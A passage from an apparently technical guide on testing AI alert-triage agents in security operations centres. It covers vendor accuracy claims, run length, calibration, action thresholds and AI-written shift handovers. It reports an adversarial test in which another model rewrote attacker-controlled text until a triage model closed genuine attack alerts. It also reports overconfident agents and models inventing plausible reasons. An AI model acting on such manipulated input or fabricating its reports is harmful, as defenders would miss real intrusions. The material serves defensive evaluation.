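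There is also more than one way to correct for chance. In *AStockArena* (2026), a test of financial AI agents, two sets of annotations agreed on 94.4% of cases for one measure. Kappa was 0.48, but an alternative called Gwet's AC1 was 0.94. For the agent that missed half the attacks, AC1 would be 0.99. A supplier can report whichever statistic looks better, so a team should ask for four counts: attacks caught, attacks missed, harmless alerts escalated and harmless alerts dismissed. The team can calculate the miss rate from the first two.

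### Two suppliers' figures

Stellar Cyber, which sells a SOC platform, publicised trials of its Auto Triage software around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour*, the trials ran for 124 days at customers' sites and the software evaluated 138,475 alerts. It closed 8,047 of them as false positives (64% of its verdicts) and escalated 1,875 as real threats. Analysts and the software reached the same verdict 99.7% of the time.

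These figures imply only about 12,570 verdicts, or 9% of the alerts evaluated. In its press release, Stellar Cyber applies the 64% to all 138,475 alerts, which would mean about 88,600 closures. Perhaps the software groups several alerts into one case, but neither account explains the difference. The company calls the study independent but doesn't name who conducted it.

Neither account gives the number of real attacks or the miss rate, and neither figure can be worked out from the 99.7% agreement rate. If that rate covers all 12,570 verdicts, analysts and the software disagreed on about 38. If all 38 were attacks that the software wrongly closed, the miss rate would depend on how many of the 1,875 escalations were real attacks. It would be about 2% if all of them were, and about 28% if only 100 were. Any attacks that both the analysts and the software missed would raise the rate further.

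The accounts also don't mention whether analysts judged alerts without seeing the software's verdict, or whether anyone adjudicated disagreements. Stellar Cyber's product documentation, *Alert Auto Triage*, describes a normal workflow in which the software classifies alerts first and analysts then "override or confirm" the verdict. If the trials worked this way, the 99.7% mainly shows how rarely analysts overruled a verdict they could already see. Their feedback also influences later verdicts, so the software may have changed during the trials. The release refers readers to a separate document for the methodology, and a buyer should look there for these details. Stellar Cyber still keeps a human review step because, it says, a single missed attack could lead to a disaster.

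CrowdStrike (2025) describes testing its agents against the decisions of Falcon Complete, its team of analysts who handle customers' alerts. It reports over 98% accuracy for its triage agent across alerts about devices, identities and cloud systems. A footnote defines accuracy as the share of the agent's decisions that match the team's, so this figure is also raw agreement.

CrowdStrike's reference is probably better than most, because an experienced team that handles many intrusions should make fewer mistakes than newly hired analysts. But the company also trains its agents on the team's decisions, so an agent can learn the team's blind spots and then score well for sharing them. Falcon Complete analysts also review the agents' outputs in their daily work, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the analysts whose decisions were used for scoring had seen those outputs. It also doesn't give a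 miss rate or the number of attacks.

### How long a run has to last

How long a run must last depends on how many real attacks occur, because harmless alerts don't help measure the miss rate. If an agent misses a share p of attacks, its chance of catching all n attacks in a run is (1 − p)^n. To find the miss rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time, the team solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

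An agent that catches all of 30 attacks could thus still have a miss rate of about 10%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 attacks without a miss. If one alert in 200 is an attack, that means 60,000 alerts. Each miss raises the requirement:

| Attacks missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Attacks needed to show less than 1% | Alerts, if one in 200 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
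| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 126,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 | 156,000 |

The team has to choose a row before the run starts. If it extends the run after every miss until the agent passes, a poor agent gets several chances, and the risk that it passes rises above 5%. The calculation is also valid only if the attacks are independent, so fifty alerts from one intruder count as one attack.

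Few SOCs see enough attacks to collect 300 incidents quickly in a parallel run. Peters and Hencinski give illustrative figures of about 500 alerts and two or three incidents a day for Expel, which monitors many customers. At that rate, collecting 300 incidents would take about four months. A company with 50 alerts a day and the same proportion of incidents, about one in 200, would need more than three years. The supercomputing centre in Yang and colleagues' study had 11 successful attacks in four years, so it would need over a century, or less if it also counted serious attempts.

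Parallel running also takes up the reviewer's time. *SherAgent* (2026), which presents a system for investigating attacks, reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity alert. If the agent and the analysts disagree on 2% of 60,000 alerts and the reviewer also checks 1,000 agreements, the reviewer has 2,200 rulings to make. At 15 minutes each, they take 550 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work.

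Even then, the 3/n rule covers only attacks that somebody found. Suppose the agent and the analysts agree to dismiss 59,000 alerts, and the reviewer checks a random 1,000 without finding an attack. By the same rule, up to 0.3% of the agreed dismissals, or about 177, could still be attacks. If the agent caught all 300 known attacks but missed another 177, its true miss rate would be 37%. This worst case is unlikely, but the sample can't rule it out, so a parallel run on real alerts alone can't establish a miss rate below 1%.

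### Adding simulated attacks to the queue

Simulated attacks partly solve this problem because the team knows the right answer even if both the agent and the analysts miss the attack. They also provide more test cases when real attacks are rare.

*SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) borrows its method from a gravitational-wave observatory that tests its detectors by inserting artificial signals at random times. The tool keeps a library of network traffic recorded during different stages of an attack, such as scanning, breaking in and taking control. It combines these recordings into a simulated attack, changes the addresses to fit the organisation's network, and plays the traffic into the SOC's sensors. The sensors raise alerts as they would for a real attack, and the analysts investigate without knowing the attack's type, target or timing. The tool then compares their reports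 with the details of the simulated attack.

The researchers tried this with 124 students working in small groups, each using one of two versions of a SOC's configuration. Of the groups using the better version, 55% identified the harder of two attacks, compared with 28% of those using the other. The method can evidently detect differences in performance, but the absolute rates are less informative because the participants were students who knew that at least one attack was coming.

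Testing an agent requires more elaborate simulations. Kersten and colleagues used the same tool and placed their attacks on unassigned network addresses to avoid clashes with real machines. That suited analysts who mostly examined network traffic, but an agent that looked up such an address in the company's inventory would find no owner or history. It might then dismiss the alert for lack of evidence, or recognise the test. Recorded traffic also leaves no trace on a laptop, so a search of the EDR would find nothing suspicious.

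Hiring a tester to carry out the attack on a machine reserved for the purpose is more realistic but more expensive. The machine needs a plausible owner, some months of ordinary use and the usual security software, so that every log the agent can search contains matching evidence.

Someone outside the analysts' shift has to keep the list of simulated attacks and be reachable at all times. Analysts who mistake a simulation for a real attack may isolate a working server or call in outside help, and the person with the list can stop them. But a real attack could hit the same machine on the same day, so that person should check the alert's details against the list before declaring it a drill. Too many simulations may also make analysts more watchful than usual, or lead them to assume that anything strange is a test.

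The team should report real and simulated attacks separately. If the agent catches all of 20 real and 280 simulated attacks, the pooled upper bound on its miss rate is 1%, but the bound for real attacks alone is about 14%. The pooled figure is valid only if the simulated attacks are as hard to catch as the real ones, and they often won't be. Testers use techniques they already know, while a real intruder may use a new one or change tactics after noticing a defender. The model's training data may also include the published attacks on which some simulations are based.

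Attacks that raise no alert still don't reach the queue. In Yang and colleagues' study, the network alerts could not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks. A team that simulates attacks designed to avoid its detection rules should count the misses separately, as failures of the detection system.

### What parallel running cannot test

A parallel run cannot measure the effects of the agent's proposed actions, because nobody carries them out. *AI as an intervention* makes the same point about medicine, where a silent trial measures a related outcome rather than whether patients do better. In a SOC, a parallel run measures whether the agent recognised the attack and chose a sensible response, but not whether that response would have stopped the attacker.

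If the agent proposes isolating the finance employee's laptop at 08:04 and the analysts isolate it at 08:31, the timestamps show that the agent was 27 minutes faster. They don't show whether isolating it at 08:04 would have kept the thief from reaching a second machine, or whether the thief would have noticed and switched to another stolen account. After 08:31, the agent is also investigating the results of the analysts' action rather than its own, so its later decisions in an incident are much less well tested than its first.

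The disruption from wrongful actions is uncertain for the same reason. The reviewer can count the harmless laptops the agent would have isolated, but the team can only estimate the disruption by asking the owners what they were doing at the time. Isolating a laptop during lunch is much less disruptive than isolating it in the middle of the payroll run. The team should also add up the proposed actions by hour. If the agent would have isolated 40 laptops in one hour because of a faulty software update, the team has learnt, without anyone losing a connection, that the hourly limit is essential.

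The team can answer some of the remaining questions by rehearsing the agent's proposed actions on spare machines. It can also run the agent against a simulated attacker in a separate test network. Because the attacker can respond to the agent's actions, this tests a whole sequence of decisions, though in a simpler environment than the live one.

The security team also won't know how analysts would use the agent's recommendations until the agent starts advising them. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a medical review, describes a similar sequence, in which a silent trial checks the system's accuracy and speed before separate studies examine how clinicians respond when they see the predictions.

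## Turning confidence scores into thresholds for action

After a parallel run, the team has a set of live alerts for which it knows the agent's confidence score and, once the alerts have been adjudicated, what happened. If alerts that score 0.95 turn out to be attacks 95% of the time, the team can calculate which actions the agent should take immediately and which it should leave to an analyst. If they don't, a threshold based on the score looks rigorous but doesn't provide reliable protection.

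### Where the score comes from

The easiest method is to ask the agent how confident it is. This works with any model, but the number tends to be too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model had correctly solved a programming task. Over 100 tasks, GPT-5.2 Codex estimated 73% on average, when 35% of the solutions worked. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the study tested programming rather than security work, but later studies are hardly more encouraging. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a forecast based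 only on how many steps the agent had taken.

A model's stated confidence can also be an artifact of its training data. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested triage on a simulated company network with 26 types of attack. The small models Canale fine-tuned for the job gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because every training example contained that number.

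Another method is to run the agent several times and use the share of runs that agree as the confidence score. This detects inconsistency but not a mistake that the agent makes every time. In ALERT-BENCH, a majority vote over three runs missed 54% of attack alerts. When Canale repeated a triage run with the model's randomness set to zero, the verdicts matched on all 169 alerts. Yet both commercial models in the study wrongly closed more than a third of the alerts that showed an attack. Asking different models doesn't necessarily help. For 87% of tasks, the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study agreed on whether an agent would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

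The most favourable result for agreement comes from *Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT* (2026), on an attack detector for internet-connected devices. The detector's score reflects how well the stages of its reasoning agree, and averaged 0.91 for correct answers and 0.73 for wrong ones. That difference is useful, but a wrong answer with a score of 0.73 could still convince a busy analyst.

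A checker's score can be uninformative too. In AIDA, the Adversary rates the strength of its objection to each verdict from 0 to 1. Tsegai and colleagues report that the rating never exceeded 0.2 in the 1,216 cases where the Judge kept the original verdict. Those cases include all 19 of the system's final mistakes, so the rating gave no warning of any of them.

Token probabilities are a third source of confidence scores. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, so if the verdict is a single word in a fixed field, the probability of "attack" rather than "harmless" can serve as a score. Not all suppliers make these probabilities available. The probabilities also depend on the reasoning the model has already written, so if that reasoning is confident but mistaken, the model may give the wrong verdict a high probability. Canale recommends calculating confidence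 this way and calibrating it on separate alerts, but didn't test the idea.

Finally, a team can fit a separate model to past outcomes. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from the internal activity of three small open models as they worked on programming and database tasks. Their method beat those that used only the generated text or its probabilities, but it requires access to the model's internals. *CorrectGuard* (2026) avoids this requirement by using a separate model to estimate whether a security filter's decision is correct.

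A SOC could do something similar with the records its agent already keeps. An obvious input would be whether any search returned a record, because ReAct dismissed nearly all attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH when its searches found nothing. But the team would need enough adjudicated attacks to fit the model. A team that buys its agent should at least ask how the score is produced, because "0.9" could be a number the agent generated or a frequency measured on past cases.

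### Comparing scores with outcomes

The team first has to express every score as a probability of attack. If the agent calls an alert harmless with a confidence of 0.9, the probability of attack is 0.1. For containment, the probability must also account for whether the agent has chosen the right target, because it can identify the attack and still act on the wrong machine, as happened in the OpenSec simulations.

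Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 80% of alerts scored 0.8 are attacks. The table shows invented results for 400 adjudicated alerts.

| Score band | Average score | Alerts | Real attacks | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90–1.00 | 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 0.70–0.89 | 0.80 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 0.40–0.69 | 0.55 | 30 | 12 | 40% | 0.15 |
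| 0.00–0.39 | 0.10 | 220 | 11 | 5% | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of alerts in each band. Here it is (100 × 0.15 + 50 × 0.20 + 30 × 0.15 + 220 × 0.05) / 400, or about 0.10. The result depends on where the team draws the bands. The many low-scoring alerts also pull the average below the larger gaps in the top bands, where the agent would be isolating machines.

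ECE also does not measure whether the scores distinguish attacks from harmless activity. As Lin, Lan and colleagues point out, a constant score can be perfectly calibrated. An agent that gave all 400 alerts a score of 0.33 would have an ECE of almost zero, since 133 of them are attacks, but its scores would be useless for choosing which alerts to act on.

The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome:

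Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the score for alert i, and yᵢ is 1 for an attack and 0 for harmless activity. A result of 0 is perfect, and scoring every alert 0.5 gives 0.25. With each alert assigned its band's average score, the agent in the table gets about 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the constant score of 0.33.

Canale measured a Brier score of 0.25 for the stated confidence of Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, which is no better than it would get by stating 50% every time. Gemini 4 scored 0.18, which is better but not nearly good enough for a team to rely on its confidence figures as stated.

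### Recalibrating on adjudicated cases

The simplest repair is to replace each score with the observed share for its band, so that 0.95 becomes 0.80. Two standard methods avoid the jumps between hand-chosen bands. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to past scores and outcomes, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Isotonic regression is more flexible but needs more cases.

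Any of these will look good on the alerts used to fit it. Replacing the scores in the table would automatically bring the ECE to zero, so the team has to test the new scores on other alerts. For alert filters in general, Ndichu and colleagues recommend splitting the data by date, such as fitting on the oldest 70% and testing on the newest 30%. A split by date resembles the agent's real use more than a random split does, because the agent will only score alerts that arrive after the fitting.

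Recalibration brings scores closer to observed frequencies but doesn't help the agent recognise attacks. In the example, the Brier score falls only from 0.13 to 0.11. Kaddour and colleagues found a more extreme case in which Platt scaling cut the ECE of GPT-5.2 Codex from 0.42 to 0.01. But the model's AUROC was only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, which Platt scaling doesn't change. Recalibrated scores for such a model would mostly lie near its 35% success rate, rarely high enough to justify a risky action.

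The choice of reviewed cases can also distort the result, because the reviewer of a parallel run rules on every disagreement between agent and analyst but only on a sample of agreements. If the team counts all rulings equally, disagreements will be heavily overrepresented and the agent will probably look worse than it is. Each sampled agreement should be weighted by the number of alerts it represents, so a case from a 1-in-20 sample counts 20 times.

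The proportion of attacks matters even more. Suppose a replay contains equal numbers of attacks and harmless alerts, and 95% of the alerts in the top band are attacks. An attack is then 19 times as likely as a harmless alert to land in that band. For the same agent on live alerts, where perhaps 1 in 100 is an attack, the odds that a top-band alert is an attack are 19 × 1/99, or about 0.19, a probability of only 16%. A team that sets thresholds using scores from a balanced test, or from a queue full of simulated attacks, will therefore act far too readily.

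Each alert type needs its own check as well. The 100 alerts in the top band might consist of 60 unusual logins, of which 57 were attacks (95%), and 40 suspicious files, of which 23 were (58%). The pooled figure of 80% is too low for the logins and too high for the files. But smaller groups make the estimates less certain. The 95% interval for 80 attacks out of 100 runs from about 71% to 87%, and for 23 out of 40 from about 42% to 71%. For a disruptive action, it makes sense to use the lower end of the interval. A team with too few cases of one alert type should keep asking an analyst about it.

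In a long investigation, multiplying the calibrated scores for each step doesn't give a calibrated score for the whole. Lin, Lan and colleagues show this with two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives 25%, but if both steps depend on the same coin toss, they succeed together half the time if they need the same side and never if they need opposite sides. With three steps that are each right 90% of the time, the whole investigation could be right from 70% to 90% of the time. The team should therefore calibrate the score for the final recommendation and use step scores only to locate problems.

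### Acting at once or asking first

Once p is a calibrated probability of attack, the choice between acting and asking for a review depends on three losses. Let D be the loss from a wrongful action, c the loss from carrying out a review, and d the extra loss if a real attack has to wait for the review.

If the agent acts at once, it causes harm only when the activity was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)D. If it asks, the team always pays for the review, and in a real attack it also pays for the delay, so the expected cost is c + pd. The cost of the action itself in a real attack drops out, because a reviewer who decides correctly would take the same action later. Acting is cheaper when

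(1 − p)D < c + pd

which rearranges to

p > (D − c) / (D + d)

The table applies this to two machines, with invented costs in dollars.

| | Employee's laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful isolation, D | 500 | 200,000 |
| Review, c | 30 | 30 |
| Delay in a real attack, d | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Threshold for acting | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Expected cost if p = 0.95: act / ask | 25 / 1,930 | 10,000 / 19,030 |
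| Expected cost if p = 0.80: act / ask | 100 / 1,630 | 40,000 / 16,030 |

The last two rows show what happens when a stated confidence of 0.95 is right only 80% of the time. For the laptop, the error doesn't change the decision because both figures are far above the threshold of 0.19. For the server, the agent acts because 0.95 exceeds the threshold of 0.91, but at the true probability of 0.80 it should ask for a review. Each such decision costs an average of $23,970 more than a review. Calibration therefore matters most where the threshold is high, but a team is likely to have the fewest past cases there to check it on. This is a good reason to leave isolating a payment server to a person whatever the score, as the earlier sorting of actions by risk does.

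The formula is only as good as its assumptions, and the reviewer's infallibility is the least realistic one. Suppose the reviewer would miss a share m of real attacks and each missed attack costs M. The threshold becomes

(D − c) / (D + (1 − m)d + mM)

For the server, if m is 10% and M is $500,000, the threshold falls from 0.91 to about 0.75. Counting actions the reviewer wrongly approves would lower it further, since any reviewer mistake makes asking less worthwhile.

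The costs also vary with circumstances. At night the wait is longer, so d is larger. If the expected loss from delay on the server rises to $100,000, the threshold drops to 0.67. When analysts have more alerts than they can read, each review also delays another, so it costs more than the $30 of analyst time. A team can handle this with a few sets of thresholds, such as one for office hours and one for nights, as long as it fixes them in advance.

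With a threshold of 0.19 for laptops, four out of five isolations just above the threshold would be wrongful, which may seem reckless. The threshold is also hard to reconcile with the earlier pass mark of at most 2 wrongful isolations in 100, although that pass mark is an average over all isolations. If the team required 98% certainty for each isolation, the same formula would imply that a wrongful isolation costs about $99,500.

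This is partly because the formula treats every case separately, whereas the harm from wrongful isolations can grow faster than their number, and frequent mistakes may lead staff to resist the arrangement. The hourly limit and the pass mark cover these risks. If they are much stricter than the formula, the team should write down why, because extra caution delays responses.

### Why dismissal needs its own threshold

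Letting the agent dismiss every alert below the threshold for acting would be a mistake. A laptop alert with a 10% chance of being an attack is worth checking, even though that chance is too low to justify isolating the laptop immediately.

Dismissing an alert costs pM on average, where M is again the cost of a missed attack, and asking costs c + pd. Dismissal is therefore cheaper only when

p < c / (M − d)

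If a missed attack on the laptop costs $50,000, the threshold is 30 / 48,000, or about 1 in 1,600. An agent that calls an alert harmless with a confidence of 0.9 leaves a 1 in 10 chance of an attack, which is 160 times the threshold. Alerts with a probability of attack between 1 in 1,600 and 0.19 should go to an analyst.

In Canale's simulation, ordinary confidence thresholds worked poorly for dismissing alerts. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite could close an alert if it was at least 70% confident that the activity was harmless. It closed 31 of the 59 attack alerts it was shown, and 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected disappeared from the analysts' queue. Canale then raised the threshold to 90% and barred the model from closing alerts that another part of the system had given a high risk score. The model still closed 17 of the 59 alerts, and 11 attacks disappeared, while false alarms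 rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

The same study simulated automatic responses. When a person reviewed every alert, the SOC contained 32 attacks in a median time of 28.7 minutes. Canale then let the model isolate targets at a confidence of 0.8 or more and close alerts it judged harmless. The median time fell to 8.9 minutes and reviews fell from 76 to 6 a day, but the SOC contained only 17 attacks. Wrongful containment was a modest problem by comparison, at 2 of 16 actions a day.

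Raising the containment threshold to 0.95 helped little. About 1.3 of the 14 actions a day were still wrongful, an error rate of roughly 9%. Calibrated scores would have kept it to 5% or less. The test covered only a day and a half, so the difference between the two thresholds is a single action. The simulated network also had far more attacks than a real one, so the rates won't carry over to a SOC.

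A team can't easily prove that a dismissal score is accurate down to 1 in 1,600. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 4,800 independently checked dismissals with no attacks among them. It is more practical to require both a low score and specific evidence before dismissing an alert. AIDA's instructions do this, and Tsegai and colleagues found that AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

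### A simulated test of thresholds and trust signals

A team also has to decide what to show analysts. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, argue that a confidence score alone misleads because it doesn't reflect how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. They propose showing a calibrated score, an uncertainty label and a recommendation that accounts for the harm each kind of error would cause.

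No analysts took part in their test, which the two researchers published in January. They trained two conventional classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled network traffic. Fixed rules then stood in for analysts using three different displays. The baseline rule escalated an alert at a raw score of 0.5. The "misaligned" rule represented an analyst who sees raw scores and escalates only at 0.7. The "aligned" rule used calibrated scores and the threshold

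t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed attack. With costs of 1 and 10, t* is about 0.09. This is the same kind of threshold as the one for dismissals, except that here the team pays for a review only when the alert proves harmless.

| Classifier | Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
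| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The aligned rule cut the weighted cost to about a sixth for logistic regression and a fifteenth for the random forest. But it changed both the threshold and the calibration, and no rule applied the 0.09 threshold to raw scores. Most of the gain may come from escalating many more alerts, which any analyst could do without a new display. Misalignment didn't consistently raise the weighted cost, since the misaligned rule had a slightly lower one than the baseline for the random forest.

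A safety rule escalates alerts labelled highly uncertain even when they score below the threshold of 0.09. The rule can't have escalated any extra alerts, because the label applies only to scores from 0.45 to 0.55, all well above the threshold.

The results support choosing a threshold by cost instead of defaulting to 0.5, and the aligned rule also had the lowest cost at cost ratios from 5:1 to 20:1. They do not show how people respond to the display. An analyst who had to handle 18,007 false alarms might well start ignoring the recommendations. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study of how people respond, with 25 students and 15 practitioners, but leave it to future work.

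### Answering only the confident cases

Letting an agent decide some alerts and refer the rest to a person is called selective prediction. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes the trade-off in terms of coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

If the agent declares an attack only at a score of 0.90 or more, its coverage in the table of 400 alerts is 25% and its risk is 20%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.70 raises coverage to 37.5% and risk to 27%, and lowering it to 0.40 raises them to 45% and 32%. Suppliers' error rates are therefore comparable only at the same coverage. An agent with 3% errors on the easiest tenth of alerts may be worse than one with 5% errors on half of them.

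Some studies summarise the whole trade-off as the area under the risk-coverage curve. *CorrectGuard* cautions against relying on that figure alone. The caution makes sense for a SOC, which will operate at only one or two points on the curve.

Low risk can still hide missed attacks, just as high accuracy can, so the team should also calculate the miss rate at each cut-off.

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the cut-off with a mathematical guarantee. For each adjudicated alert, the team measures how badly the true answer fitted the agent's scores. It then sets a limit that, say, 90% of the true answers stay within. For a new alert, the method keeps every answer within the limit. If only "harmless" or only "attack" remains, the agent can decide. If both remain, the alert goes to an analyst. In the long run, the true answer will be among those kept at least 90% of the time, even if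 the agent's scores are poor, although poor scores will send more alerts to analysts.

*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) applies a related method to alert triage and warns of a structural limit on what such a guarantee can certify when it covers all alerts together. For example, suppose an agent decides 100 of 10,000 alerts and gets 50 of them wrong. Half of its decisions are wrong, but the errors affect only 0.5% of all alerts, so the agent still meets a 1% cap on wrong automated decisions across all alerts.

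A 90% guarantee over all alerts could likewise hold even if the agent missed every attack, because attacks are rare. The team can set a separate limit for attacks, but a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 recorded attacks. With fewer, the method can never rule out an attack, so the agent can't dismiss any alert without asking an analyst.

Thresholds are harder to set for investigations with several steps. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) explains that the obvious approach is to divide the permitted error among the steps, so a 10% allowance over three steps leaves about 3.3% for each. The agent then has to refer far more alerts to human analysts than necessary, which defeats much of the purpose of automation.

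The guarantee also assumes that new alerts come from the same mix as the old ones. An attacker who changes methods breaks that assumption, and the calculation does not detect the change.

### Drift and attackers who look normal

A threshold can become unreliable even while the system behind it still seems to work. Canale trained a conventional malware detector on three months of files and tested it on the next eleven. Its AUROC never fell below 0.9986, so it still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly. But the threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another, which a team monitoring only AUROC would have missed.

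For an agent, useful warning signs include changes in the weekly number of alerts in each score band and in the share of sampled cases in each band that turn out to be attacks. If the top band doubles in size, the cause may be a software update or a real wave of attacks. In either case, the old calibration is suspect until someone has investigated. The team should refit the scores after any change to the model or detection rules, because either can alter what a score of 0.9 means.

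Past cases are a poor guide to new kinds of attack. In Canale's simulation, the complete system detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules but only 17% of other types. Confidence scores could easily have a similar gap, so before relying on them, a team should leave whole attack types out when fitting the scores and check how those attacks are scored.

Attackers can also aim for a low score. The thief using the finance employee's account might sign in during office hours, use programs the company already runs, and copy a few files at a time. Canale tested a more active attack, in which another model repeatedly rewrote text that an attacker would control. The only feedback after each attempt was whether the alert had been closed. Plausible cover stories worked better than hidden instructions. Flash-lite closed alerts for 22% of the attacks it had originally caught after one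 attempt, and for 56% within eight. The stricter rule for closing alerts reduced the 56% to 30%. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt and still 17% after four, which the stricter rule reduced to 8%.

Calibration can't solve this, because it describes the average past alert and an attacker looks for the exceptions. A limit that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence is more robust. Canale's recommended design sends severe signals and high-risk alerts straight to analysts, whatever the language model would have concluded. In the first three simulations, this rule sent analysts 102 of the 127 detected attacks, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. In three new simulations, Gemini 4 lost four.

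## Checking AI-written shift-handover summaries

A containment action usually leaves work for somebody else. If an analyst isolates the finance employee's laptop at 19:40 and the shift ends at 20:00, the night shift has to reach the employee, copy evidence from the laptop and decide when to reconnect it. It learns about these tasks from the handover summary. An agent that can read the tickets (the running record of each case) and the action logs could draft that summary in a minute, when the analysts are tired and want to go home.

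### What the next shift needs to know

A handover has to carry at least these things:

- which incidents are open, how severe they are and what state they are in
- which containment actions are still in force, and what has to happen before someone lifts them
- which tasks are pending, with a deadline and a named person for each
- which decisions the shift made, and why
- what nobody has checked yet

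The next shift acts on the summary, so a mistake in it can quickly lead to a mistake in the network. If the summary lists the employee's password as reset when somebody has only requested the reset, the night shift might re-enable the account and let the thief back in. An omission is harder to notice because the night shift also uses the summary to decide what to look at. If the summary leaves out an isolated server, nobody on that shift has a reason to ask about it.

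Mistakes also pass from one summary to the next. If each shift writes its summary from the previous one and drops one item in ten at random, an item has a 53% chance (0.9^6) of surviving six handovers, which is three days of 12-hour shifts. A false statement may even gain credibility through repetition, because by the third shift two summaries contain it, although both repeat the same error.

An agent that uses earlier summaries as a source will repeat their errors, so it should write each summary from the tickets and logs. The previous summary is still useful as a checklist. The agent should either carry each item over to the new summary or mark it closed there, with a reference to the ticket.

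### What six practitioners reported

There is little research on handovers in security teams. For *Passing the Baton* (2026), Kent, Tuptuk and Becker of University College London interviewed six members of incident response teams, which handle confirmed attacks and overlap with SOCs. They spoke to each person for an hour and asked for comments on two draft templates.

Draft A is a checklist of 22 questions based on material from the Australian Signals Directorate. Staff use it to tick off what they have covered in a separate spoken or written handover. Draft B is a ten-section form, modelled on handovers in production plants, that contains the handover information itself. It has fields for active incidents, actions taken, pending work, and decisions with their reasons, and both team leads sign it.

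Five of the six participants preferred B. The sixth, the only one from an organisation's internal team, pointed out that the ticketing system would already hold most of the information B requires. One participant had seen people treat tick boxes as a chore and thought a description field encourages them to write something useful. Participants also wanted B to be shorter.

One theme from the interviews that applies to agent-written summaries is signposting, where the handover points to tickets and leaves the technical detail there. This suits an agent well, because it could get any detail it repeats wrong, and a repeated detail doesn't change when someone updates the ticket. But signposting only works if the tickets are current. Participants described shifts so busy that the notes had to wait, and an agent can't report an action that nobody has written down.

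Summaries can also become outdated. One participant said that an entry written at 9:00 during a twelve-hour shift might no longer be true at 9:30. An agent has an advantage over a person because it can redraft the summary every few minutes, but the final version is still only as current as the agent's last reading of the logs, so each entry needs a timestamp.

Participants also valued fields for the reasons behind decisions, such as why the team judged an alert to be a false positive. Knowing the reason helps the next shift recognize when a decision no longer applies. For example, "FIN-022 stays isolated until the forensic copy is finished" is much more useful than "FIN-022 isolated". Agents can miss these reasons because people often give them aloud. A model asked to fill in a reason may invent a plausible one, so its instructions should allow it only to copy a reason from the ticket or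 enter "no reason recorded".

Three days and nights into an incident, a newcomer would have to read six handovers to get the context, and one participant said that people begin to ignore the older ones. Another proposed keeping entries in every handover until somebody removes them, which would not need AI and would prevent the gradual loss of items.

Six interviews can show that a problem exists and suggest what a template should include, but not how common the problem is or that draft B leads to better handovers. Five of the six practitioners preferred draft B. Even if they had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with anything from about 36% to almost 100% of all practitioners preferring it, and they were volunteers who answered adverts on social media. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the sample had experience of passing incidents between time zones, and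 that teams with badly failing handovers were missing. They didn't try the drafts in real handovers or ask about AI-written summaries.

### Habits from control rooms

Kent and colleagues also draw on a 2004 study by Patterson and colleagues, who identified 21 strategies by observing handovers at NASA's Johnson Space Center, two Canadian nuclear power plants, and dispatch centres for railways and ambulances. The table lists six of these strategies and what changes when an agent writes the summary.

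| Strategy | Among people | With an AI-written summary |
|---|---|---|
| Read-back | The incoming person repeats the main points and the outgoing person corrects them | Still needs an outgoing analyst who knows the cases |
| Same order every time | Both sides notice when a topic is missing | A program can fix the fields and refuse to leave one blank |
| Unambiguous transfer of responsibility | Everyone knows who is in charge, and from when | A person has to accept each incident, because the agent can't |
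| Writing a summary before the handover | The outgoing person goes back over the shift | The agent does the writing, so this review may disappear |
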